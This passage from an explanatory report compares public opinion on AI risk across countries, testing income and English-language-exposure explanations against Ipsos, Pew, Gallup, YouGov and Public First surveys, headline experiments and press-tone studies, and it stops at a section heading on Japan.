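The income explanation is also vague about whose gain matters. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 25 of the 37 countries, most people who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, but most expected it to benefit their country in only 18. Someone may expect AI to help her write letters but ruin her industry. People in the West were especially likely to make this distinction.

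Gallup skipped people who had never heard of AI. A median of 81% had heard of it, but the share is likely to be lower in poorer countries. If the people skipped would be more nervous about AI once they had heard of it, Gallup's results make poorer countries look more optimistic than they are.

### Help or harm before ChatGPT

The results of an older survey are the opposite of what the income explanation predicts. In 2021, Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next two decades, as part of the World Risk Poll, a project of the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation. According to the foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), 39% expected mostly help, 28% expected mostly harm, and 30% had no opinion or didn't know.

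People in poor countries were unusually worried. In Lloyd's Register Foundation's *People and countries with lower incomes most wary of potential harms*, the share expecting mostly harm from AI was 35% in low-income countries and 34% in lower-middle-income ones. It was 51% in Eastern Africa and 13% in Eastern Asia, which includes rich Japan and South Korea as well as China. But it was also 34% in the United States, so fear of harm did not rise or fall steadily with income.

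The foundation suggests that people in some countries may see AI as a way of reinforcing existing global bias and discrimination. If so, people in poor countries may have been worried because they expected to lose from AI. People who expect to gain from AI could then still view it more favourably, even if people in poor countries are not more likely to expect a gain.

The 2019 round of the poll also fits the income explanation poorly. According to The Next Web's *Study reveals big regional divides in views on AI risks*, 49% of people in Latin America and the Caribbean and 47% of North Americans expected mostly harm, compared with 11% in East Asia. That year's question described AI as "machines or robots that can think and make decisions", which may have made the answers more negative, but the wording wouldn't explain why Latin Americans, who are much poorer than North Americans, were about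 as worried.

Results for Southeast Asia show how much such comparisons depend on who is sampled. In Ipsos' online surveys, Southeast Asians are among the most optimistic people in the world about AI. But Roupakia notes in *Artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia* that in the World Risk Poll, 36% of men and 30% of women in the region expected AI to be mostly beneficial, compared with 42% and 35% globally. The online panels probably included more of the people with the most to gain from AI.

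Worry about AI in Africa looked low by 2025, when only 31% of Kenyans and 24% of Nigerians told Pew they were mainly concerned. Opinion may not have changed since 2021, because feelings about AI in daily life are different from expectations of harm over twenty years. If it did change, national income is unlikely to be the reason, since countries' ranking by income hardly changed in those four years.

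### Why countries and persons can differ

Even a strong correlation between national income and fear would not show that richer people are more afraid. Inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups is called the ecological fallacy.

| | Share with low income | Worried, low income | Worried, high income | Worried, whole country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 70% | 35% | 25% | 32% |
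| Richer country | 30% | 50% | 40% | 43% |

The richer country has a larger share of worried people, although in both countries people with low incomes are 10 points more likely to worry. Something about the richer country, such as its news or its politics, adds 15 points to worry in both income groups. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the last column alone that becoming richer makes a person more afraid, or that poor people are calm because they expect to gain.

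Researchers who have data on individuals in many countries can estimate the two patterns separately. A simple model is

worry = a + W × (person's income − country's average income) + B × (country's average income) + u + e

where *W* compares people within the same country, *B* compares countries, *u* covers everything else that is particular to a country and *e* everything else that is particular to a person. *W* and *B* can have opposite signs because average income is linked to many other national characteristics that affect everyone in a country. The income explanation needs both, since it is about what people expect for themselves and about the country they live in.

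Pew Research Center found that concern about AI is somewhat more common in high-income countries, but that within countries it is more common among people with lower household incomes and less education. In the 2021 World Risk Poll, people with low incomes were also warier of AI than others, even in high-income countries.

Awareness of AI also relates to concern differently across countries than within them. Across the 25 countries in Pew's 2025 survey, the correlation between the share who had heard a lot about AI and the share who were mainly concerned is about 0.36, though with so few countries this could be chance. Within many countries, people who have heard more about AI are less likely to be mainly concerned. In 2026, 26% of Germans who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing.

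This distinction also resolves most of the paradox in Gallup's "worried West", because countries with many daily users can be worried even if those users are less worried than other people. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used AI.

Patterns across countries sometimes match those among individuals. In many middle-income countries, people with more education and higher incomes are more likely to expect AI to reduce jobs, as are people in richer countries. Pew attributes much of this difference within countries to poorer people being less sure. Pollsters need data on individuals to tell whether a correlation between countries also holds among them.

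*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) comes close to modelling both levels. It uses a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Its model of support for regulating AI includes country fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline, so people are compared only with their compatriots. Within countries, support rose with income, education, age and perceived risk from AI. But the fixed effects absorb all differences between countries, including national income, so the model can't estimate *B*. Seven countries would be too few to estimate it well anyway.

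Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulations, some of which put safety first and others innovation. People preferred safety in all seven countries, though in China the preference was not statistically significant. It was strongest in three rich countries, Britain, Germany and the United States, and weakest in China and India. Lundgren and Tallberg link the weaker preference there to a wish for growth driven by technology. Yet people with high incomes, high education and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety less than others did. Pooling the countries may explain some of this contrast between rich countries and well-off people, if the sample had more well-off people in China and India.

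### From a favourable view to calm about catastrophe

The last claim in the chain, that people who view AI favourably pay less attention to catastrophe, is the hardest to test. None of the questions from Pew, Gallup or the World Risk Poll mentions extinction or loss of control. Public First asked about the destruction of humanity, but only in six rich countries. The two lowest totals were in Spain, which has the lowest income per person of the six, and Germany, which has one of the higher ones.

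At least 45% of Zeng and Sun's Chinese participants apparently wanted companies to build AI and also thought it might end humanity. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that between 2024 and 2025, the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% to 59%, while the share who said the products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. This is only modest evidence against the claim that favourable views reliably reduce fear, because the people who became more favourable may not be the ones who became more nervous.

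Expected gains may still affect how much people think about a catastrophe. Someone who hopes AI will get her a better job may rarely think about extinction, but call it a serious risk when a pollster mentions it. Husan Chahal, a researcher at the National Bureau of Asian Research, told Cave that many governments, especially in Asia, present AI mainly as a tool for development. She said this doesn't mean they are unconcerned about catastrophic risks, which may just be less prominent in their priorities. If the same is true of the public, people in poorer countries would rarely mention extinction when answering an open-ended question, but would be about as likely as people in rich countries to call it a risk when asked directly.

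## Exposure to English-language warnings about AI

Most of the worried Western countries in Gallup's 2026 results are English-speaking, and exposure to warnings in English may explain why. Most people who warn of an AI catastrophe work for American or British companies, universities and charities, and they write in English. Readers in English-speaking countries therefore see the warnings first. People elsewhere who don't read English see them when a journalist translates them or a politician repeats them.

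In September 2026, for example, *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, told readers about a letter from more than 1,200 employees of American AI laboratories and a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in protest. It also quoted European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, who had told the European Parliament that if the people developing the technology were clear about the danger, politicians should be too.

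The news that carries these warnings also carries reasons to doubt them. The article reports that Donald Trump called the extinction risk a hoax on 14 September, and that the French company Mistral accused OpenAI and Anthropic of exploiting safety incidents to promote rules that would stifle competition. Someone who follows the news closely hears both sides, so the exposure explanation also depends on the warnings making the stronger impression.

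### Neighbours, bilinguals and news readers

If exposure to English-language warnings affects fear of AI catastrophe, countries that share a language should give more similar survey answers than neighbours that don't. Austrians should answer like Germans, and English-speaking Canadians should be closer to Americans than to people in Quebec. Quebec is a particularly good test because its people share a federal government and much of an economy with other Canadians but get most of their news in French. A poll of 2,000 Canadians would include about 450 people from Quebec, so a gap of less than about five points between Quebec and the rest of Canada could be due to chance.

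If English-language warnings about AI make people more afraid of catastrophe, then in countries where English is a foreign language, people who read English should fear it more than those who don't. To test this, pollsters would have to compare people of similar education and income. In most countries, English readers are better educated and better paid, and such people tend to be less concerned about AI in general, so a simple comparison could hide an effect of reading English.

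Heavy news readers should also be more afraid than people who rarely follow the news. Pew's results seem to contradict this, since people in many countries who have heard a lot about AI are less likely to be mainly concerned. But Poushter and colleagues report only how much people had heard or read about AI, not what they had heard. A German who has heard a lot about AI may have heard mostly about office software. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether respondents had heard of scientists warning that AI could end humanity, but they would need to ask this after the extinction question so as not to suggest the answer.

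### The English-speaking gap in general attitudes

The best evidence for the exposure explanation is an August 2025 YouGov survey of nine Western countries. People in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain.

| Answer | Four English-speaking countries | Five European countries |
|---|---|---|
| AI's drawbacks will outweigh its benefits | 31–36% | 14–27% |
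| AI's benefits will outweigh its drawbacks | 25–28% | Higher, up to 49% in Spain |
| Worried about AI's effect on their future career | 33–36% | 21–28% |
| The same, aged 18 to 29 | 40–49% | 23–38% |

The ranges in the first row don't overlap, so each English-speaking country was more pessimistic than every European one. If the nine countries were ranked at random, the four English-speaking ones would take the top four places only once in 126 times, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. It also seems to have lasted. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a 2026 survey, also of nine countries, in which 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons thought AI was already harming society, compared with 35% of people in continental Europe.

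But these four countries also have close political ties and share some media owners. Denmark doesn't fit the explanation well either. Danes are among the best speakers of English as a foreign language, so many of them could read the warnings in the original, yet 42% expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, the second-highest share after Spain. The Dutch also speak excellent English, but they were among the most worried in Gallup's survey. Ability to read English therefore doesn't predict concern very well, although the two surveys asked different questions.

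The gap also appears on subjects that have little to do with catastrophe. YouGov asked about AI's effect in 17 areas and subtracted the share of negative answers from the share of positive ones. On creative culture, the result was −25 in Britain, +17 in Italy and +30 in Spain. On job security, it was −56 in Britain but slightly positive in Italy and Spain. Warnings about extinction would not obviously make Britons more pessimistic about the arts. English-language coverage of other complaints about AI might, but that explanation is broader than exposure to warnings of catastrophe.

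The countries were closer together on extinction, with 9% to 16% of respondents naming robots or AI among the three most likely causes, compared with 53% to 65% for nuclear war. YouGov's article gives only the range, so the English-speaking countries may have been at the top of it. Even then, no two countries could differ by more than seven points, while Americans, Britons, Canadians and Australians were up to 22 points more likely than some Europeans to expect AI to do more harm than good. The relative difference could still be large, since 16% is nearly twice 9%.

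### France beside the United States

A year later, Public First asked directly about the destruction of humanity, and the French gave almost the same answers as Americans. The French figures in the table come from Clubic and the American ones from Blaze Media.

| Answer, September 2026 | France | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 12.2% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 23.5% | 20% |
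| Moderate risk | 26.6% | 26% |
| At least a moderate risk | 62.3% | 63% |
| Pause development | 48.3% | 48% |
| Continue development | 33.4% | 31% |

Only the first row shows a difference that is clearly too large for chance. The exposure explanation predicts that fear should be much more common in Britain, Canada and the United States than in France, Germany and Spain. Germany and Spain were lower, but France was close to the United States, at 35.7% against 37% if the top two answers count as fear.

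The warnings had reached France by then, but Germans and Spaniards could read about them too, and Germans generally speak better English than the French. Exposure to the warnings therefore explains the French result only if French media gave them more attention than German and Spanish media did. That may be true, since Mistral makes AI a matter of national interest in France, but it needs evidence from the coverage. Without such evidence, exposure could explain any result, because one could always assume that frightened countries had heard more.

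French opinion may also have changed a great deal between August 2025 and September 2026. But the two surveys probably differ largely because their questions covered different topics. French people may see more everyday benefits in AI than Americans do and still consider it about as likely to destroy humanity. If so, the gap YouGov found mostly reflects views of AI in general, and catastrophe warnings explain it poorly.

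### What frightening headlines do

Experiments can show whether warnings cause fear, but surveys can't, because people who already fear AI may seek out articles about its dangers. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, randomly assigned people to read different kinds of news about AI. The study tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation, but its results are also relevant to whether warnings cause fear.

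Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines about existential risks, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in style.

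| Effect of existential-risk headlines, compared with no headlines | February 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 scale | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| The same, 1–10 scale | Not asked | +0.31 (not significant after adjustment) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1–5 scale | +0.18 | +0.12 (not significant after adjustment) |

Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and some of those would look true by chance, so they adjusted their significance tests. The rise in perceived existential risk on the five-point scale remained significant after the adjustment both times. The result on the ten-point scale is weaker, because the measured rise of 0.31 is a little over half the size of a 0.25 rise on the five-point scale, which is equivalent to about 0.56 on ten points.

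If answers were spread as in the invented example of two equally fearful countries, a rise of 0.28 points would cover the whole gap between the highest and lowest countries in Public First's poll. Differences in exposure could therefore plausibly produce gaps as large as those pollsters find between Western countries, provided the effect lasts.

Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, so it is uncertain whether the effect of the headlines lasts. Participants answered questions about AI with five alarming headlines fresh in mind. In ordinary life they would read them over weeks, among other stories, and the effect might fade between headlines or build up. The participants, including the control group, were Americans and Britons who had already lived through the warnings of 2023. The same headlines might have a larger effect on people who had never encountered the idea of AI catastrophe, or a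 smaller one if the idea struck them as absurd.

The question about capability is also ambiguous. It asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so a participant could raise her rating because she now thought AI could cause the problem in principle. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions on how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant they would be. The text of their article does not estimate how much the headlines raised the perceived likelihood of an existential catastrophe, which is closer to what most pollsters ask about.

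The headlines about extinction raised concern about existential risk more than concern about immediate harms. If catastrophe warnings caused the gap between English-speaking countries and continental Europe, that gap should be larger on extinction than on AI in general. YouGov's results show little sign of this, and the gap between France and the United States is smaller on extinction.

All the participants lived in Britain or the United States and read English, so the experiments can't show whether the same warning works as well in translation. Researchers could test this by giving Germans, for example, the same headlines in German, attributing some to American scientists and others to German ones. That would also show whether a foreign source makes a warning easier to dismiss.

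Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that messages about extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and can't connect extinction to their own lives. If they are right, warnings may raise the share of people who call extinction a risk without making many think of it unprompted. English-speaking countries would then stand out less on open-ended questions than on direct ones. This fits the small difference between American and Dutch answers in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys.

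### What newspapers in four languages printed

Even if headlines strongly affect fear of AI, they can explain national differences only if people in some countries see more of them. The most direct test would be to count stories about extinction by AI in each language. Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, measured something related, the anxious tone of 1,682 headlines about AI. The headlines ran from June 2022 to May 2023 in one national and one regional newspaper in each of Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States.

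The Guardian and the New York Times published the most headlines about AI, followed by the two Spanish papers and then the two German ones, while both French papers were in the bottom half. Three years later, the French were more afraid than the Spanish, the opposite of what we would expect if the amount of coverage mattered most. However, these counts cover all news about AI and come from before most of the 2023 warnings.

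Sanguinetti and Palomo scored each headline on nine features and combined the scores into an index. A headline scored higher if, for instance, it presented AI as acting by itself, used the future tense or asked a question. Mentioning a danger, such as AI escaping human control, also raised the score but was only one of the nine features. The Manchester Evening News ranked first, ahead of the Guardian and the New York Times. Le Monde, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung and La Voz de Galicia ranked lowest.

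This seems to support the exposure explanation, but the San Francisco Chronicle ranked below the French paper Ouest France and the German paper Münchner Merkur, which were fourth and fifth, so language alone doesn't determine the tone. Some regional papers also had very few headlines, which makes their positions unreliable. The index is also weak for comparing languages because it gives higher scores to headlines that are easy to read, and Sanguinetti and Palomo measured this with the Flesch Reading Ease score, a formula devised for English. German headlines may look calmer partly because their long compound words lower that score.

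The index shows little sign that the first warnings made headlines more anxious. It began to fall in national and regional papers in March 2023, the month of the open letter calling for a pause. Over the whole year after ChatGPT's release, it fell by about 7% in national papers and rose by 61% in regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo link the regional rise to papers that had hardly covered AI and suddenly printed a great deal about it.

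*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa and finds that outlets prioritize different risks in different countries. An Indian and an Australian who both read English-language newspapers may therefore have quite different ideas of AI's dangers. Coverage also differs between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets within the United States.

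The sample is mostly English-language articles, so it may miss concerns expressed in the native languages of countries such as India and South Africa, a limitation noted in the study. This is a serious gap for the exposure explanation because India would be one of the best places to test it. Hindi and English newspapers there cover the same country and government, and many people read only one of the two. A researcher could count the stories about extinction in each, then ask readers of similar income and education how likely they think extinction is.

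The same kind of count could answer the French question. For the two weeks before Public First began its interviews on 13 September 2026, a researcher could calculate the share of stories in Le Monde, the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, El País and the New York Times that mentioned that AI might destroy humanity. If exposure explains the poll, Le Monde's share should be close to the New York Times's and clearly higher than those of the German and Spanish papers.

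## Concern outside English-speaking countries before and after the 2023 warnings

Ipsos has asked people in more than twenty countries the same question about AI since late 2021. By June 2023, people in most countries outside the English-speaking world had become much more nervous. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, so it is hard to say how much of the increase in nervousness the 2023 warnings caused.

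### The two statements

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter on 22 March 2023. The letter called for a six-month pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to pause. It also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and it mentioned propaganda and the automation of jobs. The signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause.

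The Center for AI Safety followed on 30 May with a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed it too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no date or probability and did not explain how extinction might happen. If either text changed people's minds, the letter probably had more effect on survey answers about losing control of AI, and the statement on answers about extinction.

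International news agencies carried both the letter and the extinction statement, so readers of French, German or Japanese newspapers could learn about them within days. Other news at the time varied by country. In Italy, the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy at the end of March, and OpenAI withdrew it there for about four weeks, so Italians read about the blocked chatbot and the letter in the same weeks. Nobody seems to have counted the stories about either statement by language. The study of headlines in four languages ended in May 2023, too early to include most reports of the extinction statement.

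### What a before-and-after comparison needs

A rise after the warnings is weak evidence by itself, because something else may have raised fear at the same time. Comparing two changes is a better test. Pollsters would ask the same question before and after the warnings, both in a country where people met many of them and in one where people met few. The estimated effect is

(after − before in the more exposed country) − (after − before in the less exposed country)

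Suppose the share who see a risk of extinction rises from 30% to 45% in the more exposed country and from 20% to 30% in the other. The estimate is 15 − 10 = 5 points. The subtraction removes anything that raised fear equally in both places, as well as lasting differences in how people answer, such as a habit of agreeing. The estimate is right only if the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the warnings. With 1,000 people in each of the four polls, the margin of error is nearly 6 points, so the 5 points could be chance.

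ChatGPT is the main obstacle to using this method for 2023. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the letter. The subtraction would remove ChatGPT's effect if it had unsettled everyone equally, but it worked better in English than in most other languages, and OpenAI didn't offer it in China. The people who saw the most warnings therefore probably also had the most contact with ChatGPT. Ipsos didn't run a poll in January or February 2023, which would have helped because any rise up to then could not have come from the letter.

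### Nervousness in the Ipsos AI Monitor

The Ipsos AI Monitor measures general concern by asking people whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. Ipsos names each wave after its year of publication, but it interviewed people for the 2022 wave between 19 November and 3 December 2021, according to the World Economic Forum (2022), a year before ChatGPT's release. It conducted interviews for the next wave between 26 May and 9 June 2023, according to *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (Ipsos, 2023).

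The extinction statement therefore came out on the fifth of fifteen days of interviews. Anyone who answered before then could have heard of the letter but not the statement. Ipsos presumably knows when each person answered, so it could compare early and late answers. If 30% of the 22,816 respondents had finished before 30 May, the comparison would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points across all 31 countries. Within a single country of 1,000 respondents, the margin would be about 7 points, too wide to be of much use. People who answer quickly may also differ from those who answer late, so Ipsos would have to compare people of similar age and education.

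The table gives the share who said AI made them nervous. The figures for 2021 come from Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and the others from the reports Ipsos published in 2023 and 2026. A dash means those reports give no figure.

| Country | Late 2021 | Mid-2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 51% | 69% | 64% | 67% | 67% |
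| Britain | 50% | 65% | 64% | 61% | 62% |
| Canada | 49% | 63% | 63% | 64% | 67% |
| United States | 52% | 63% | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Italy | 26% | 50% | 43% | 44% | 45% |
| France | 32% | 52% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| Sweden | 37% | 53% | 56% | 55% | 57% |
| Netherlands | 36% | 50% | 49% | 52% | 47% |
| South Korea | 32% | 44% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Germany | 37% | 46% | 44% | 46% | 41% |
| Poland | 30% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 37% |
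| Spain | 48% | 51% | 48% | 51% | 52% |
| Japan | 20% | 23% | 25% | 29% | 31% |
| China | 30% | – | 34% | – | 40% |

Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) reports that nervousness rose by an average of 12 points across the 24 countries in both of the first two waves. The average rise was 14.5 points in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, and 11 in the other twenty countries. The exposure explanation predicts a larger rise in the English-speaking countries, but the difference of about 3.5 points is small compared with the variation among the other twenty, where the rise ranged from 1 point in South Africa to 24 in Italy. Without Australia, the difference would be about 2 points. France and Italy, where most people get their news in a language other than English, both had larger rises than any of the four English-speaking countries.

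The 2021 figures suggest that the 2023 warnings did not create the gap between English-speaking countries and the rest. In late 2021, nervousness was already about 14 points higher in the four English-speaking countries than in the other twenty. By mid-2023 the gap was about 17 points, so about four-fifths of it existed before ChatGPT, the letter or the statement. Earlier English-language warnings could have produced the 2021 gap, since well-known scientists had been speaking about the dangers of AI for years, but so could films, politics or a general distrust of technology companies.

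Better-educated people outside the English-speaking world are more likely to read English and follow foreign news, so comparing education levels is another way to test the exposure explanation. Nervousness rose from 40% to 54% among people with the most education and from 41% to 51% among those with the least. The 4-point difference between these rises is consistent with the exposure explanation, but it could also reflect educated people's earlier use of ChatGPT or the change in the mix of countries surveyed between the waves. The rises in the highest and lowest income groups differed by only one point.

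Other surveys make it unlikely that the rise came only from changes in who joins online panels. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* also found growing concern in the United States in August 2023, among 11,201 adults from randomly drawn addresses. However, this confirms the rise in only one country, where most people speak English.

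### Little movement since 2023

Nervousness averaged 52% across countries in 2023, 50% in 2024, 52% in 2025 and 50% in 2026, though the set of countries changed a little. Ipsos attributes the original jump to the arrival of ChatGPT and says that nearly all the growth in nervousness over the five waves happened then. After 2023, nervousness fell slightly in Italy, South Korea and Germany. If warnings about catastrophe steadily raised nervousness, it should have kept rising as people outside the English-speaking world heard more of them.

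Japan doesn't fit Ipsos' account. Nervousness there rose by only 3 points between 2021 and 2023, but by another 8 in the next three years, a little in every wave. The slow rise may have happened because both the technology and the warnings took longer to reach Japanese speakers, or because people became nervous as AI entered their offices. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in Japan in 2023, and if the other waves were about as large, the 11-point rise is well outside the margin of error.

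Year-to-year changes are less reliable. In Chile, the share who were nervous rose from 51% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, then fell to 50% in 2026. Ipsos interviewed only about 500 Chileans in 2023, and two samples of that size can differ by about 6 points by chance alone.

The balance of opinion can also shift toward concern without a rise in nervousness. Between 2025 and 2026, Pew recorded a 7-point rise in Dutch concern, but the share of Dutch people who told Ipsos that AI made them nervous fell by 5 points. Excitement also fell by 5 points, which probably explains most of the difference, because someone who becomes less excited can move into Pew's "more concerned" group without becoming more nervous. Poland shows the same pattern, with an 8-point rise in Pew's survey, a 3-point fall in nervousness and a 5-point fall in excitement. In Sweden, excitement hardly changed, so the 9-point rise that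 Pew found there needs another explanation.

Hankook Research's yearly figures on fear of AI in South Korea begin in April 2023, after the letter. Like Ipsos's figures, they show that Korean opinion has been stable since then, but they don't cover the period before the letter.

### Rogue programs and runaway defence systems

Asking about AI going wrong on its own would be a better test than asking about nervousness. In Ipsos' predictions surveys for both 2022 and 2023, an average of about 27% of respondents expected a rogue AI program to cause trouble, according to the World Economic Forum. The average was therefore not already rising when the warnings began, although individual countries may have moved in opposite directions. Showing an effect of the letter would require answers to the same question from the end of 2023 or later.

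Between 22 September and 6 October 2023, Ipsos asked people in 30 countries how real they thought the threat was that an AI-based defence system would break free of human control and become a threat to humanity. The survey was for the Halifax International Security Forum, a yearly defence meeting in Canada. Ipsos' *Attack of the drones* (2023) reports that on average 60% of people across the 30 countries thought the threat was real. The share was 76% in Indonesia, 64% in the United States, 59% in Canada and 45% in Sweden. The question is closer to extinction than the one about a rogue program, and the survey covers far more of the world than Public First's poll of six Western countries.

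Ipsos added the question after the 2023 statements, so the results can't show how those statements affected opinion. Indonesians were more worried than Americans or Canadians, which suggests that people can have this fear without exposure to English-language warnings, though Ipsos' Indonesian panel is urban and educated. Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025*, a page where people bet on the next result, gives the average as 60% again in 2024. If that second-hand figure is right, fear of runaway defence systems stayed level after 2023, as nervousness did.

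The Halifax survey also included an older question, whether the revolution in digital technology would destroy democratic freedoms. The average share who agreed rose by 2 points between 2022 and 2023, to 59%, with larger rises in Brazil (8 points), Sweden (7), Japan (4) and Spain (4). This average rise was small compared with the one on AI, which suggests that the nervousness Ipsos found in June 2023 was mostly about AI rather than technology in general. The comparison is loose because the digital technology question covers one year and the AI question eighteen months.

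### China in 2019 and 2023

Ipsos did not include China in its 2023 wave, so the best evidence on how concern changed there comes from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institution. Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Cognition and Empowerment*, compare the academy's surveys from July 2019, with 4,000 valid responses, and July 2023, with 5,000. The academy's researchers chose 20 cities of different sizes and used quotas to match the population. The results describe only adult internet users in China's larger cities.

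Average agreement with the statement "I worry about AI harms", scored out of 100, rose by nearly 10 points between the surveys, among younger and older people and at both levels of education. The score is not the percentage of people who agreed. If Yang and Zhang converted it from a five-point scale, as they did for another question, the average respondent moved by about half a step on that scale. Optimism about AI fell over the same period.

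Yang and Zhang do not report any question on extinction or loss of control, and other results suggest the worry was about more ordinary harms. When the academy asked which recent AI news people had followed, the most common answer, at 49.4%, was fraudsters using AI for phone and online scams. Two months earlier, police had publicised a case in which a company representative in Fuzhou lost 4.3 million yuan to such a scam in ten minutes. People were also more anxious than in 2019 about failing to keep up with technology.

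Attention to AI as a topic fell from 67.5 to 59.8 out of 100. This fits poorly with the exposure explanation, because the public became more worried while saying it followed the subject less. Yang and Zhang see the drop as a sign that early enthusiasm had worn off. The academy's two surveys were also four years apart, so they can't show whether worry rose steadily from 2019 or all at once after ChatGPT.

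In the Ipsos series, nervousness in China rose from 30% in late 2021 to 34% in 2024, while it rose about 13 points in the four English-speaking countries. This 9-point difference is larger than the one between those countries and the rest in 2023. The exposure explanation predicts this, because people in China see less English-language news and could not easily use ChatGPT. But nervousness also rose little in Japan and Spain, where people had access to ChatGPT, so lack of access can't be the only reason it rose less in China. By spring 2026, the Chinese figure had reached 40%.

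### Where a rise is shown

In the Ipsos surveys, nervousness rose between 2021 and 2023 in France, Italy, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Belgium, Poland, Hungary, South Korea, Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Peru. Each rise was larger than chance would normally produce, assuming that Ipsos' samples were about as large in 2021 as in 2023. In the academy's surveys, people in urban China became more worried about harm. The two statements could have contributed in all of these countries, but ChatGPT is enough to explain the rise in most of them. Nervousness in Italy has fallen since 2023, which suggests that part of the rise there came from the dispute over the blocking of ChatGPT.

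In other countries, it is unclear whether opinion changed. Between 2021 and 2023, nervousness rose by 1 point in South Africa, 3 in Spain and Japan, and 6 in Colombia and Turkey, but these increases could all be due to chance. Malaysia's 7-point rise, in samples of about 500, is a borderline case. The later rise in Japan is real, but its timing doesn't match that of the warnings.

The Ipsos surveys can't show whether concern changed in 2023 in Indonesia, Thailand or Singapore, which were not included in 2021, or in Vietnam and Nigeria, which were in none of these waves. Ipsos surveyed India both times, but the results are barely comparable because its method changed. In 2021 it interviewed Indians online. In 2023 it interviewed about 1,800 of its 2,200 Indian respondents face to face, and by 2026 it was back to an online sample of well-off households. Ipsos leaves the earlier Indian results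 blank in its 2026 tables, which is another reason to be cautious about the sharp rise in Indian nervousness that Stanford HAI reported for 2025.

No country outside the English-speaking world seems to have a published survey series on fear of extinction itself that begins before March 2023 and continues after May. The closest is Zeng and Sun's 2021 Chinese survey, but nobody has since asked a comparable group the same question.

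### The warnings of September 2026

The warnings from Anthropic staff and the letter from employees of American AI laboratories were better timed for a before-and-after comparison than the 2023 warnings, because pollsters had collected data earlier in the year. Ipsos had interviewed people in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April, and Pew had finished its 2026 survey by June. ChatGPT was no longer new, so its release can't confound the comparison as it did in 2023.

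There are no published answers to Public First's September questions from France, Germany or Spain earlier in the year, so a before-and-after comparison is not yet possible. If Public First again asked people in France and Germany the question about AI's effect on society from its survey published in June, it would provide the first answers from before and after the September warnings in a non-English-speaking country, though they would be about AI in general rather than catastrophe.

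The Halifax survey could be more informative. If Ipsos repeats it in the same weeks as in 2023, it will reach people just after the September warnings. Its question mentions a threat to humanity, and at least one earlier round is available for comparison. The change in each country since the previous round could then be compared with how much its press had published about the warnings. A large rise in Sweden, where the fear was least common in 2023, would be better evidence of the warnings' effect than another high figure from Indonesia.

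## Japan and the idea of a robot-friendly culture

In every wave of the Ipsos AI Monitor since late 2021, Japanese people have been less likely than Americans, Germans or South Koreans to say that AI makes them nervous. The best-known explanation is the robot-friendly culture thesis, which attributes the difference to Japanese religion and popular culture. Researchers have mostly tested it by asking about robots, which gives only indirect evidence about AI, since someone can be fond of a robot dog and still fear a computer system that nobody can switch off.

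### Spirits, comics and factories

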